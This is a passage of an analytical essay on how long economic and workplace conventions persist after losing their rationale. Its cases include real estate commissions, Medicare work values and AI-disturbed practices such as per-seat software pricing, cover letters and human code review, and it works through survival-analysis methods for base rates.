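Sellers sued, and the National Association of Realtors (NAR), the agents' trade group, announced a settlement in early 2024. Starting August 17, 2024, agents could no longer advertise offers of payment to buyers' agents on the shared databases of homes for sale, and buyers had to sign agreements with their own agents. Many people in the industry expected commissions to fall.

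Commissions fell briefly and recovered. The average buyer's agent received 2.42% in the third quarter of 2025, up from 2.36% a year earlier, according to Redfin's *The Average Buyer’s Agent Commission has Risen Slightly* (2025). The difference is $240 on a $400,000 house. The 2025 rate was roughly the same as when the National Association of Realtors announced the settlement. Redfin is a brokerage, and its figures cover only its own agents and the partners it refers customers to, but other sources report similar trends. Anywhere Real Estate, a large owner of brokerages, also reported roughly flat rates, according to The Real Deal (2025). Acosta (2026), in *Two Years After the Commission Shakeup, Real Estate Fees Went Up*, put the full cost for both agents in the mid-5% range as of June 2026. Acosta works for Offerpad, which buys homes directly from sellers and so has a reason to emphasize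 what agents cost. Doyle (2026), writing from the agents' side in July 2026, reached the same conclusion in *Nearly Two Years After the NAR Settlement, Compensation Hasn’t Changed Much*.

The settlement changed where agents could advertise the seller's payment to the buyer's agent, but sellers could still make it. Real Estate News' *After a year of NAR’s new rules, commissions are … up?* (2025) reported that they mostly did. A seller who refuses may lose buyers who have saved just enough for a down payment and can't also pay an agent $10,000. The Real Deal quotes a Redfin broker who says that buyers of homes under $500,000 rarely negotiate the commission because they are struggling to afford the house. When there are few buyers, sellers have little power to refuse. The effect of the new rules will be easier to judge when sellers regain the advantage.

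No single body can end the convention on agents' commissions. A court can forbid a particular rule, as the Supreme Court did in 1975 with lawyers' minimum fee schedules, but millions of sellers and buyers would still have to change how they negotiate. Each of them pays a commission perhaps once in a decade, while agents depend on commissions for their income every year.

### Medicare's estimate of a doctor's time

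Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, pays for doctors' services according to a scale of relative value units. One part of the scale, the work value, covers the doctor's own effort and depends on how long a service takes and how intense it is. A committee run by the American Medical Association (AMA) recommends values using data from practicing doctors. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, can accept or reject each recommendation in whole or in part, according to the *May 2026 Efficiency Adjustment Fact Sheet* (2026) from ASNC, which represents heart-imaging specialists.

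If doctors can now read a scan in 20 minutes instead of 30, they have little to gain by saying so. According to TechTarget, CMS has complained that the surveys behind the values are subjective and have low response rates, and that only a small share of services is reviewed each year. The agency also worries that respondents "may have inherent conflicts of interest", according to a news story reprinted by the blog Awesome Capital (2025).

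From January 2026, CMS applied an "efficiency adjustment", a 2.5% cut to the work values of most services that doctors do not bill by time and to the estimated time for the procedure itself, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Office visits, behavioral health and some other services were exempt. Medicare calls the exempt services "time-based", although the work values of the others also rest on estimates of time. The American College of Cardiology's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025) adds that the 2.5% comes from five years of the productivity adjustment in a Medicare cost index, that CMS will repeat the efficiency adjustment every three years, and that codes new in 2026 are exempt.

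A procedure with a work value of 10 is now valued at 9.75, which cuts the payment for the doctor's work from $334.00 to $325.65 at the 2026 rate of $33.40 per unit. The rules require CMS to offset such changes elsewhere in the fee schedule, so part of the money went back to doctors through a slightly higher rate per unit. The adjustment therefore moved income from surgeons and other specialists toward doctors who mostly see patients in an office.

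The adjustment corrects old estimates very slowly. If every future cut were also 2.5%, a work value would take until the 28th cut, in 2107, to fall by half. A new tool could halve the time a procedure takes within a year or two. CMS can still revalue a single service much faster, but doing so means returning to the surveys it distrusts.

Doctors' groups objected strongly. ASNC pointed out that the index measures productivity across the whole economy, and that the cut applies even to services the AMA committee had only recently reviewed. The American College of Cardiology's *Efficiency Adjustment Explainer* (2025) complained that doctors now get a productivity cut without the yearly inflation increase that hospitals receive. Congress softened the first year with a temporary 2.5% increase in all rates. The expiry of that increase at the end of 2026 is the main reason the basic rate will fall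 2.31% in 2027, according to KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026). KFF says Congress may return to broader payment reform in its next session.

CMS took only about six months to put its proposed rule into force because it could act despite these objections. The rule adjusted the estimates of time and effort but kept the convention of basing payment on them. VMG Health's *How the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Could Affect Physician Compensation Models* notes that many doctors' pay formulas also depend on Medicare's work values, so an employer may have to revise its contracts after Medicare changes a number. Because Medicare still uses the convention, the convention's lifespan is censored for forecasting purposes.

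### Renewals, vetoes and what happens without a deal

Three things do most to set the lag in these cases: how often the parties can reopen the arrangement, how many of them can say no, and which rule applies if they fail to agree. A simple model shows how the first two combine. Suppose an agreement comes up for renewal every L years, n parties must all approve a change, and each approves with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that a renewal brings change is q = pⁿ. If the convention becomes obsolete at a random point between renewals, the parties wait L/2 years on average for the first chance, and then another L years for each failed attempt:

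average wait = L × (1/q − 1/2)

With p = 80%, the model gives these waits in years:

| Years between renewals | One party decides | Three must agree | Seven must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 14.5 | 42.7 |

The railroad union had seven crafts with a veto in 1985. Real parties are not independent, and one that knows it can block a deal may hold out for a better price, which would lengthen the waits. But a large enough loss can lead the parties to reopen a contract early, as happened with Coca-Cola when sugar was expensive.

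The model also assumes that the old arrangement continues until everyone agrees to change it. This was true for the railroads, because the law kept existing work rules in force during long rounds of negotiation and mediation. Congress briefly reversed that in 1963, and under the resulting award the railroads cut more firemen's jobs in two years than in the previous quarter-century of bargaining. Emergency Board 177 nevertheless concluded in 1970 that imposed solutions had failed, because the dispute continued and the award had become "a battleground for litigation". The board may have been right about labor peace, but measured by jobs, the award was the largest single event in the convention's history.

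A forecaster should therefore find out what happens if talks fail, and whether anyone can change that. For conventions that depend on a rule, the forecaster should predict separately when the rule will change and how much practice will change afterward. Someone who had predicted the 2024 real estate settlement perfectly would still have been wrong if they had assumed that commissions would change with the rules.

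How long a convention lasts also depends on who loses when it ends. A small group whose whole income is at stake, like the firemen, will fight to keep it for as many years as possible. Thousands of customers who can each buy something else, like Coke drinkers, may stop resisting once prices rise everywhere. The savings from ending a convention may also be spread so thinly that nobody campaigns for them, which seems to partly explain why real estate commissions have lasted.

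### When the protection is fair

Calling all this inertia is unfair to some of the people involved. A fireman who took a railroad job in 1950 had given up other careers for seniority that the railroad had promised to honor. Bottlers built plants relying on permanent franchises, and *Fortune* reported in 1951 that nobody would finance a plant without one. The doctors' complaint about inflation is also reasonable. If Medicare's general rates have not kept up with costs, an outdated work value may make up some of the difference, and cutting it could leave a practice worse off than an accurate payment system would.

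For a forecast, though, it matters whether the protection covers the people or the arrangement. The 1962 presidential commission proposed that a dismissed fireman with five years' service receive 60% of his pay for 36 months, or 1.8 years' wages. A railroad would have recovered that in under two years, leaving aside the cost of retraining. The offer protected individual firemen reasonably well, but the union refused it. Severance pay could not compensate the union for having no firemen left to represent. Emergency Board 177 reported that a new formula combining the jobs of fireman and brakeman became possible only after the firemen's union merged with three others in 1969.

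Compensation can also delay the end of a convention. A fireman who joined at 25 and had just over ten years' service at the 1963 award could have kept his rights until he retired at 65, in about 1993. When a convention ends by attrition, its last use comes very late but is unusually easy to predict, because the forecaster can look up the ages of the people it protects. If 7% of them leave each year, half are gone in under ten years. A cash buyout can end the convention in months, so a serious offer to pay the people who would lose from the change is a good reason to raise the hazard rate, provided those people hold the veto.

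## Estimating a base rate from past cases

The lags in the cases so far range from about five years, for typewriters that hid the line from the typist, to ninety years and counting for QWERTY, if QWERTY is obsolete at all. A forecaster with a new case should start from how such cases turned out, and then ask how the new one differs. Nobody keeps a register of abandoned conventions. Economists do keep large records of how technologies spread, which looks similar, but averages from those records may not apply to conventions.

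### What the large datasets measure

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average, based on 15 technologies in 166 countries. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimated 42 years from 25 technologies in 139 countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, added mobile networks, electric cars, and solar and wind power, and estimated 41 years from 31 technologies. The three studies share much of their data and method, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

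These lags are inferred from how use of a technology grew over time. Use grows steeply at first and then more steadily, so a curve that is still bending suggests a recent start. For steam and motor ships, Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft puts the start at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Counting from the American steamboat patent of 1788, the lags are 25, 80, 113 and 171 years. For nearly a third of the 1,278 country-technology pairs, the method gave an adoption date more than ten years before the invention, and Comin and Hobijn excluded those pairs.

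None of these figures is a persistence time, and a technology's adoption lag may not overlap with its persistence time. American telephone companies had tried automatic switches by the early 1900s, which ended the adoption lag, but the persistence time did not begin until about 1917, when operators became obsolete at AT&T.

The averages also mix rich and poor countries, and much of a 45-year average reflects the late arrival of technologies in poor countries. Some late adopters had no old convention to displace. Fink and colleagues found that developing countries, which skipped much of the landline era, use 4G networks about 35% more intensively than rich countries do.

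Newer technologies reach countries sooner. In Comin and Hobijn's draft, a technology invented ten years later arrived 4.3 years faster, and this speedup was almost the same before and after 1950. Fink and colleagues' average lags fall from 117 years for spinning spindles (1779) to 56 for solar cells (1954) and two for 4G (2009). Some of that fall could be an artifact, because their 4G data stop in 2023. No country could show a lag longer than 14 years, and the average leaves out any country that starts later.

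Faster arrival of new technologies does not justify shortening persistence times in the same proportion. Comin and Mestieri measured how intensively countries use a technology separately from when it arrives. Over two centuries, the gap between rich and poor countries narrowed in arrival dates but widened in intensity of use. Quick arrival evidently does not guarantee heavy use, and heavy use is closer to what ends a convention. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that, across about 115 technologies, spread stopped looking logistic once the measure included how much each adopter used the technology as well as how many adopted it, which is a reason for caution about fitting logistic curves.

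### A small table of durations

A forecaster has to collect persistence times by hand. This table uses the cases from earlier sections and takes half of use as the end point. A plus sign marks a censored case.

| Convention | Rationale lost | Fell below half | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typewriters with hidden printing | 1895 | about 1900 | 5 |
| Firemen on freight and yard diesels | 1959 | 1966 | 7 |
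| The five-cent Coke | about 1945 | by 1955 | 10 |
| Line shafts in factories | 1904 to 1917 | 1920s | about 15 |
| Operators for local calls at AT&T | 1917 | late 1930s | 20 |
| Watts as a guide to a bulb's brightness | about 2015 | still in use | 11+ |
| Crop shares that ignore soil quality, Illinois | 1978 | still in use in 1995 | 17+ |
| Percentage commissions for real estate agents | about 2005 | still in use | 21+ |
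| The QWERTY keyboard | 1936, if ever | still in use | 90+ |

Most of these dates are judgments. The starting years for light bulbs and commissions are rough guesses at when LED bulbs became cheap and when buyers could search most listings online. The figure for line shafts is the middle of a range from 5 to 25 years.

Two other cases are harder to add to the table. Office work fell below half of paid days in 2020 and then recovered, so including it requires a rule about reversals, such as counting a convention as ended only if its use is still below half three years later. Hourly legal fees could be included as a censored case, meaning one that has not yet ended, but if AI removed their rationale only two or three years ago, they would add only two or three years of evidence.

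### Endings divided by years at risk

The simplest estimate assumes that every convention in the class has the same chance of ending in any year:

hazard rate = number of endings ÷ total years at risk

A convention's time at risk starts when it loses its rationale and stops when the convention ends or, if it has not ended, when someone last checked. Suppose a reference class has ten conventions. Six ended, after 5, 8, 12, 15, 20 and 30 years, which adds up to 90 years at risk. Four are still in use after 20, 30, 40 and 60 years, which adds another 150.

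hazard rate = 6 ÷ 240 = 0.025 a year

median persistence time = 0.693 ÷ 0.025 ≈ 28 years

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, and for small hazards this shortcut gives nearly the same answer as compounding the hazard year by year. A new convention in this class has a 22% chance of ending within ten years. Because the hazard is constant, the median remaining life is 28 years even for a convention that has already lasted 30.

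Engineers estimate equipment failure rates the same way. For defense systems, the National Academies describe dividing the number of failures by the total running time of every unit tested, including those that never failed. *Practical Bayesian Analysis for Failure Time Data* gives the reciprocal, total test time divided by the number of failures.

Dropping the censored cases greatly shortens the estimated median. Without the four survivors, the forecaster has six endings in 90 years, which gives a hazard of 0.067 per year and a median of about ten years. The survivors add no endings but account for 150 of the 240 total years. Treating them as if they had all ended today gives ten endings in 240 years and a median of 17 years, which is still far too short.

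The method also works only if the censoring is unrelated to what happens next. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), a guide for cancer researchers, gives the example of patients who leave a trial because the drug is making them ill. Those patients differ from the ones who stay, so the usual formulas give misleading results. The Illinois leases meet the condition because their record stops in 1995 for reasons unrelated to the leases. The estimate would be misleading if a historian stopped following a trade just as it began to change its prices.

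The precision of the estimate depends on how many conventions in the sample have ended, and hardly at all on the size of the sample. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US measurement agency NIST, notes that a test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 do. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of endings, r, and a rough 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by e^(2/√r) to the estimate multiplied by it. With six endings the factor is about 2.3, so the interval around the median of 28 years is about 12 to 63 years. With twenty endings the factor would be about 1.6.

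The table of real cases has five endings in 196 years at risk, which gives a hazard of 0.026 per year and a median lifetime of 27 years. Without QWERTY, it has five endings in 106 years and a median of 15. Since including QWERTY nearly doubles the median, and whether it belongs in the table depends on a few small studies of typing speed, a forecaster should report both numbers.

### When the hazard changes with age

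There are often reasons to doubt that a hazard is constant, though the assumption is convenient. Clark and colleagues describe patients recovering from surgery, whose risk falls over time, and leukemia patients, whose risk rises. A convention that depends on old machines or on the careers of protected workers should have a rising hazard, since machines wear out and workers retire.

Suppose the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to age. The best-fitting growth rate is twice the number of endings divided by the sum of the squared durations, counting the censored ones. For the ten invented cases this is 12 ÷ 8,258, so the hazard rises by about 0.15 percentage points a year. The same data then give quite different forecasts:

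| | Constant hazard | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a new case ends within 5 years | 12% | 2% |
| Median life of a new case | 28 years | 31 years |
| Median further life of a 30-year-old case | 28 years | 13 years |

The choice hardly affects the median for a new case, but it greatly affects the estimated chance of an early end and the forecast for a convention that is already old, which are often the forecasts people want.

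The ten cases themselves give no sign of a rising hazard. In their first 20 years they had five endings in 160 years at risk, or 3.1% a year, and afterwards one in 80, or 1.3%. With so few endings this could easily be chance. A forecaster who doesn't want to assume any shape can use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Clark and colleagues explain. Each time a convention ends, the forecaster multiplies the share surviving so far by the fraction of those still at risk that got through. For the ten cases the share reaches one half at year 20:

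9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 0.5

The median is 20 years by this method and 28 years with a constant hazard. Because this method relies on so few assumptions, it gives no estimate beyond year 60, the longest duration on record.

### Gott's rule, when there is no reference class

Some conventions have no obvious comparable cases, but we can still forecast how long they will last from their age. In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that middle half, the Wall's future is three times as long as its past, and at the end it is a third as long. The Wall therefore had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

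The general rule, which Gott published in 1993 in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, is

probability of lasting at least Y times the present age again = 1 / (1 + Y)

The median remaining life therefore equals the present age. The 95% interval runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. By 1995, farmers had been able to use a soil map instead of the crop-share custom for 17 years, so the rule gives a 50% chance that the custom would last another 6 to 51 years.

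The physicist Carlton Caves has argued since 2000 that Gott's rule fails once the age is known. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), he notes that the rule gives a woman celebrating her 50th birthday one chance in three of living past 150. The rule also doesn't fit things with a constant hazard, such as an atom, whose chance of decaying in the next year is the same whatever its age. Under Gott's rule, by contrast, the yearly hazard is roughly one divided by the age in years, or 10% for a convention ten years past its rationale and 2% for one fifty years past.

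Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, identifies the error in Gott's method. Half of all things now in progress are in the first half of their lives, but that holds only across the whole collection, young and old together. Once you learn the age of one of them, the correct step is to take your prior beliefs about durations, rule out every duration shorter than that age, and rescale the remaining probabilities. This gives Gott's numbers only if your prior probability for a duration T falls off as 1/T², with no preferred timescale.

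Caves tested this by offering Gott a bet. In 1999 members of Caves's department owned 24 dogs, six of them over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each of the six an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 per dog, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, that the dog would not live that long. Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, before any of them reached twice its 1999 age.

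In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) replied that the rule applies to a dog picked at random, not to the oldest dogs, which are special by definition. He also reported a test on the 313 heads of state and government in power on May 27, 1993, in which the 95% interval was right for 295, wrong for 17, and undecided for one. That is close to 95%, but it doesn't answer Caves, who agrees that the rule works across an unselected collection. The test is also easy to pass, because the interval's upper limit is about 1,500 times its lower limit.

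Gott and Caves are closer on practice than on theory. Gott accepts that records of similar cases can give tighter forecasts. For Bill Clinton, 127 days into his presidency, Gott's rule gave a range of 3 to 4,953 more days in office. The terms of earlier presidents narrowed the range to 72 to 4,295 days, and adding the constitutional limits narrowed it to 226 to 2,796. Clinton served 2,795 more. Caves calls Gott's rule the best bet when no time scale is identifiable. Conventions usually do have time scales, such as the length of a contract, the life of a machine or a working career. The crop-share custom is one of the few exceptions for which Gott's rule is reasonable, because nothing in it expires or wears out.

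Gott's rule has two further difficulties when applied to conventions that AI has made obsolete. Gott would not use the rule at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. A forecaster who studies a convention because a new tool has just undercut it is also observing it at a special moment. The forecaster must also choose whether to measure the convention's age from when it began or from when it lost its rationale. For a 60-year-old pricing convention that lost its rationale three years ago, the rule gives 20 to 180 more years using the first age and 1 to 9 using the second.

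### The conventions nobody remembers

A reference class drawn from books and articles will contain too many long-lived conventions, so forecasts based on it will overestimate how long conventions last. Economists write about QWERTY because it lasted, but hardly anybody writes about a form that offices dropped six months after it became pointless.

Long-lasting conventions are also overrepresented, even without the effect of fame, when someone collects cases from the conventions in use today. Suppose that two conventions lose their rationale every year, and one lasts another 2 years while the other lasts another 40. Their average persistence time is 21 years. At any time, though, about 2 of the short kind and 40 of the long kind are in use. A forecaster who lists them all finds that 95% are the long kind and that the average total persistence time is 38 years.

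Economists face this problem when they study unemployment. *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* (2021), from Australia's central bank, explains that household surveys tend to miss short spells without work because they begin and end between interviews, so the unemployed people in a survey have usually been out of work for longer than is typical. *How Long is a Spell of Unemployment?* sampled a set of completed spells the way the main American survey does, compared the inferred durations with the true ones, and found that even the best inferences were seriously biased.

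A few forgotten cases can change a base rate a lot, because a convention that ended quickly adds one ending to the count but very few years to the total. Suppose we had forgotten ten others like the ten invented conventions, and each had ended after two years. Including them gives the class 16 endings in 260 years and lowers the median from 28 years to 11.

Some long-lived conventions are missing from the literature too. A pointless weekly report that nobody complains about may go on for decades without anyone writing about it. Still, more of the missing conventions probably ended quickly, since a convention that nothing holds in place is unlikely to last.

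One partial repair is to count years at risk only from when the case came to notice. A convention listed because it was still in use in 1985 could not have ended in 1970, so its survival before 1985 is not evidence of durability. QWERTY became famous with David's article that year, so it would contribute 41 years instead of 90. The crop-share custom would contribute none, since the survey that documented it is also the last observation. The table then has five endings in 130 years at risk, and the median falls from 27 years to 18. A stricter version would apply the same rule to commissions and light bulbs, which are in the table partly because they are still around, and would give a median of about 14.

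It is better to avoid the bias when choosing the cases:

1. Pick a dated source that lists conventions without regard to how long they would last, such as an office manual, a trade's standard contract or a price list. A 1985 office manual would probably cover typing pools and telex numbers on letterheads along with the working week.
2. List every convention in it, or draw a random sample if there are too many.
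3. Decide which ones have lost their rationale, and when, before finding out what became of them. Someone who doesn't know the outcomes should do the dating if possible.
4. Trace all of them to the same closing date. If a convention drops out of the records, enter it as censored at its last sighting.

Making a list this way takes much longer than collecting famous examples. The precision of the estimate depends on how many conventions on the list have ended, and these accumulate faster than one might expect because the list includes conventions that ended quickly.

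### Splitting the class by what holds a convention in place

NIST's handbook advises engineers to analyze each cause of failure separately, and to treat a unit that failed from some other cause as censored on that date. Conventions can most naturally be divided by what keeps them in place: mutual expectation, interdependence, or contracts, incomes and rules. A convention that disappears only because its whole trade has disappeared counts as censored, since nobody gave up the convention itself.

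If a class that hasn't been split mixes fragile and durable conventions, its average hazard can fall over time even though no convention's own hazard changes. Suppose half the conventions have a 10% chance of ending each year and half have a 1% chance. The average hazard starts at 5.5%. After 20 years most of the fragile ones have ended, and the survivors' average is 2.2%. The pooled rate would be wrong for a new case of either kind.

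The table of real cases is too small to split properly by what kept each convention in place. Interdependence protected line shafts and telephone operators, and that group has two endings in 35 years at risk. Contracts, incomes and rules protected firemen, the nickel Coke and commissions, which have two endings in 38. Mutual expectation is the main explanation for QWERTY, crop shares and watts, and none of the three has ended in 118 years at risk. Dividing endings by years gives that last group a hazard of zero, which can't be right. When there are no events, a common rule of thumb sets the upper limit at three divided by the years at risk, here about 2.5% a year. Even that limit is probably too low, since these conventions are in the table largely because they lasted.

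With thin groups, a compromise between the group's own rate and the pooled rate works better than either. Suppose the ten invented cases split into a fragile group, with four endings in 60 years, and a sturdy one, with two in 180. The pooled hazard of 0.025 is equivalent to two endings in 80 years, so the forecaster adds those to each group as if they were extra data:

fragile group: (4 + 2) ÷ (60 + 80) = 0.043, a median of 16 years instead of 10

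sturdy group: (2 + 2) ÷ (180 + 80) = 0.015, a median of 45 years instead of 62

Using a weight of two endings is a judgment call. A forecaster who is confident that the groups differ could use a weight of one, and the choice matters much less once each group has a dozen endings of its own.

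## Early cases from AI: software seats, job applications and code review

The table of past cases contains no convention that AI made obsolete. However, AI has recently disturbed three well-documented conventions: charging for business software by the number of users, using tailored cover letters to judge applicants, and requiring a person to review every change to a program's code.

### Software sold by the seat

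Companies that rent out business software usually charge per user, or "seat". Nordqvist (2026) explains in *AI agents are changing how businesses pay for software* that a business with 500 employees who need an application buys roughly 500 seats and can predict the year's bill. As long as people did the work, the number of users was a fair guide to how much the software was used. An AI agent, a program that carries out a series of tasks with little supervision, can answer customers or update records without occupying a seat.

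Suppose a customer service department pays $195 a month for each of its 100 software seats, and AI agents let it manage with 60. The vendor's seat income falls from $19,500 a month to $11,700, while its computing costs go up. If the vendor charged ten cents for each action an AI agent takes, the department's agents would have to take 78,000 actions a month to replace the lost seat income.

Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, has changed how it charges for AI agents several times. It first charged $2 per conversation. On May 15, 2025, it added credits that work out at $0.10 per action, such as updating a customer's record, which made conversations with fewer than 20 actions cheaper (Salesforce, 2025). Customers could also convert user licenses into credits and back. A month later it was selling add-ons from $125 per user per month, with unmetered use by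 employees. In December 2025, chief executive Marc Benioff suggested that agents would go back to per-user pricing because customers wanted predictable bills, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce says per-user pricing will be new AI norm*.

Salesforce continued to experiment with pricing. Forrester's *AI Agents Become Economic Actors* describes a Salesforce license that gives a customer unlimited use of its agents for a fixed fee over two or three years. In June 2026, according to SentiSense's *Salesforce Unveils Agentforce Help Agent and Outcome-Based Model*, the company launched a customer service agent that customers pay for only when it resolves an issue without human help. On September 3, it introduced packages at $195, $395 and $550 per user per month, which include between 500,000 and 2.75 million credits, enough for 25,000 to 137,500 standard actions. By October, Salesforce was charging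 by the credit, conversation, user and resolution at the same time, according to Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026).

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, was more direct when it announced its new usage charges, writing that the value of software "outgrows what seat count alone can capture". Since December 3, 2026, it has metered AI credits, the steps in automated workflows, and requests that an agent resolves by itself. Customers still pay for seats, and they pay for usage only above an included allowance. Extra credits cost $0.01 each and extra automation steps cost $0.50 per thousand, according to TechRepublic's *Atlassian Will Meter Rovo and Automation Dec. 3*. If a company that pays $10,000 a month for seats exceeded its allowances by 50,000 credits and a million steps, it would owe another $1,000, and seats would still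 make up 91% of its bill.

Surveys of vendors show a faster change. Kyle Poyar, who writes the software pricing newsletter Growth Unhinged, found in spring 2025 that the share of vendors charging by the seat had fallen from 21% to 15% in a year. Flat fees had fallen from 29% to 22%, and hybrids of subscription and usage charges had risen from 27% to 41%. Enterprise DNA's *AI SaaS pricing keeps fragmenting away from pure per-seat* reports that hybrids were still the most common model in the 2026 edition, at 37% of more than 230 companies. The fall from 41% may only reflect a different set of respondents. About half of the 2025 respondents had less than $5 million in annual recurring revenue, so the survey is a poor guide to where customers spend their money.

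*SaaS pricing models*, from Vertice, a firm that helps companies buy software, reports that per-user pricing fell from 35.0% of pricing models in the first quarter of 2026 to 31.4% in the third, while pure usage pricing rose from 34.0% to 37.1%. Hybrid pricing made up the remainder, about 31% in both quarters.

In both surveys, well under half of vendors charge only by the seat. But in Poyar's survey the share was already 21% a year earlier, when agents were barely on the market, so a forecaster using that measure would have to conclude that the seat-pricing convention ended before AI disturbed it. A better measure would be the share of software spending that still depends on the number of users. Neither survey gives that figure, but the Atlassian example suggests it is probably much higher than the share of vendors that charge only by the seat.

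The end of 2024 is a reasonable date from which to count per-seat pricing as obsolete, since thousands of organizations had already bought agents priced per conversation when Salesforce introduced credits in May 2025. That date applies only to work that agents can do alone, because per-seat pricing still makes sense for software that people operate themselves.

Charging per seat also makes bills predictable, a benefit that has nothing to do with measuring work. Frontier notes that Microsoft told *Fortune* in March 2026 that its customers preferred per-user pricing. Vertice warns that under a usage contract, one busy month can use up a large share of a year's budget. Vendors face a similar problem, as Growth Unhinged found that those charging by usage or outcome struggle to predict their own revenue. Metering alone does not provide this predictability, which helps explain why both companies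 kept seats and added meters to them.

The fixed-fee license is a more serious rival because it makes the bill predictable without counting users. Its weakness is that the vendor can lose money. Forrester reports that Salesforce's chief revenue officer accepts losses on some of these deals, but Salesforce may not want to do so indefinitely.

Contracts also slow the move away from per-seat pricing. Salesforce's existing customers keep their current prices under its new packages, according to Subscription Insider's *Salesforce Includes AI Credits in New $195 and $395 Editions* (2026). Charging by results, the option furthest from per-seat pricing, is still rare. The consulting firm Bain found that only about 10% of AI companies and seat-based vendors adding metered AI charges do it.

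### The tailored cover letter

Employers used to learn something about a candidate from a cover letter written for one particular job, because writing it took effort. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that a signal is informative when sending it is easier for good candidates than for poor ones, so that only the good ones find it worthwhile.

Suppose a tailored letter raises a freelancer's chance of winning a $100 job by five percentage points, so the letter is worth $5. A programmer who knows the subject can write it in ten minutes, and one who doesn't needs half an hour. If both value their time at $20 an hour, the letter costs the first about $3.30 and the second $10. Only the first will write it, so an employer who receives a tailored letter can infer that the applicant knows the subject. Once software can write the letter in seconds, both will send one, and the employer can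 no longer make that inference.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, where programmers apply for small jobs with a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal matched the job, and click records to measure how long the applicant spent on the proposal. In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that wrote proposals automatically, and the data show which applicants used it.

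Before language models came into wide use, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, a substantial premium when prices ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to pay it, since more tailored proposals came from applicants who had put in more effort and were therefore more likely to finish the job successfully.

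Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for a tailored proposal fell sharply. Among proposals written with the site's own tool, the better-tailored ones now came from applicants who had spent less time on them. Tailoring also no longer predicted whether the person hired would complete the job.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated how losing the signal affects hiring. They built a model of the market from data before language models, removed the written proposals, and let employers choose on price and on visible facts such as an applicant's reputation on the site. In this simulation, the best fifth of applicants won 19% fewer jobs and the worst fifth won 14% more. The visible facts explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Better programmers also tended to charge more, so they won fewer jobs when price mattered more.

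Galdin and Silbert's simulation assumes that proposals carry no information and that employers find nothing to replace them, so it is probably closer to a worst case than to a forecast. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same site in *Signaling in the Age of AI* and agree that AI made cover letters less informative. They found no evidence that the overall hiring rate or wages had changed, but they warn that the loss could be worse in markets where employers have fewer other credible signals. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because in the simulation the share of jobs filled falls by only 1.5% and average wages by 5%. Most of the damage is in who gets the work, which the overall hiring rate doesn't measure.

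The loss of this convention's rationale can be dated unusually well, to April 2023 on Freelancer.com and perhaps a few months earlier elsewhere, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If the convention ended when employers stopped paying extra for a tailored letter, it outlasted its rationale by at most about two and a half years, because they had stopped by November 2025, when Galdin and Silbert published. If it ends only when employers stop asking for letters, it is still in use, because the site's applicants still write proposals.

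Applicants probably keep sending cover letters because each expects the others to. An applicant who sends none may look uninterested, even though a polished letter now means very little. AI has also made the letters almost effortless to write, so applicants have less reason than before to complain about them. Employers could end the custom on their own by no longer asking for letters, and would be most likely to do so if applications surged. Cui, Dias and Ye expect that AI could flood employers with applications where applying is less restricted than on Freelancer.com, and reading uninformative letters would then take employers considerable time.

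### Human review of every code change

Programmers who work together usually submit each change as a *pull request*, a proposal to add it to the shared program. At many companies, another programmer reads it before it goes in. The reviewer may catch mistakes and also learns what the new code does. This review was practical because writing code took much longer than reading it.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they got accepted each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company had reached its target by the tenth month.

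| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company also had more active developers by the end, so for every 100 pull requests before the mandate there were 310 afterwards, while the number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5. People reviewed about 89 of the 100 and commented on about 39. Afterwards, they reviewed about 211 of the 310 and commented on about 65. They were reviewing more code than before, but much of the extra reviewing consisted of approving changes without comment.

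Reverts, in which developers undo a change after accepting it, did not become more common as a share of pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The revert rate misses unnoticed bugs and is weak evidence of whether the code will be hard to maintain in five years.

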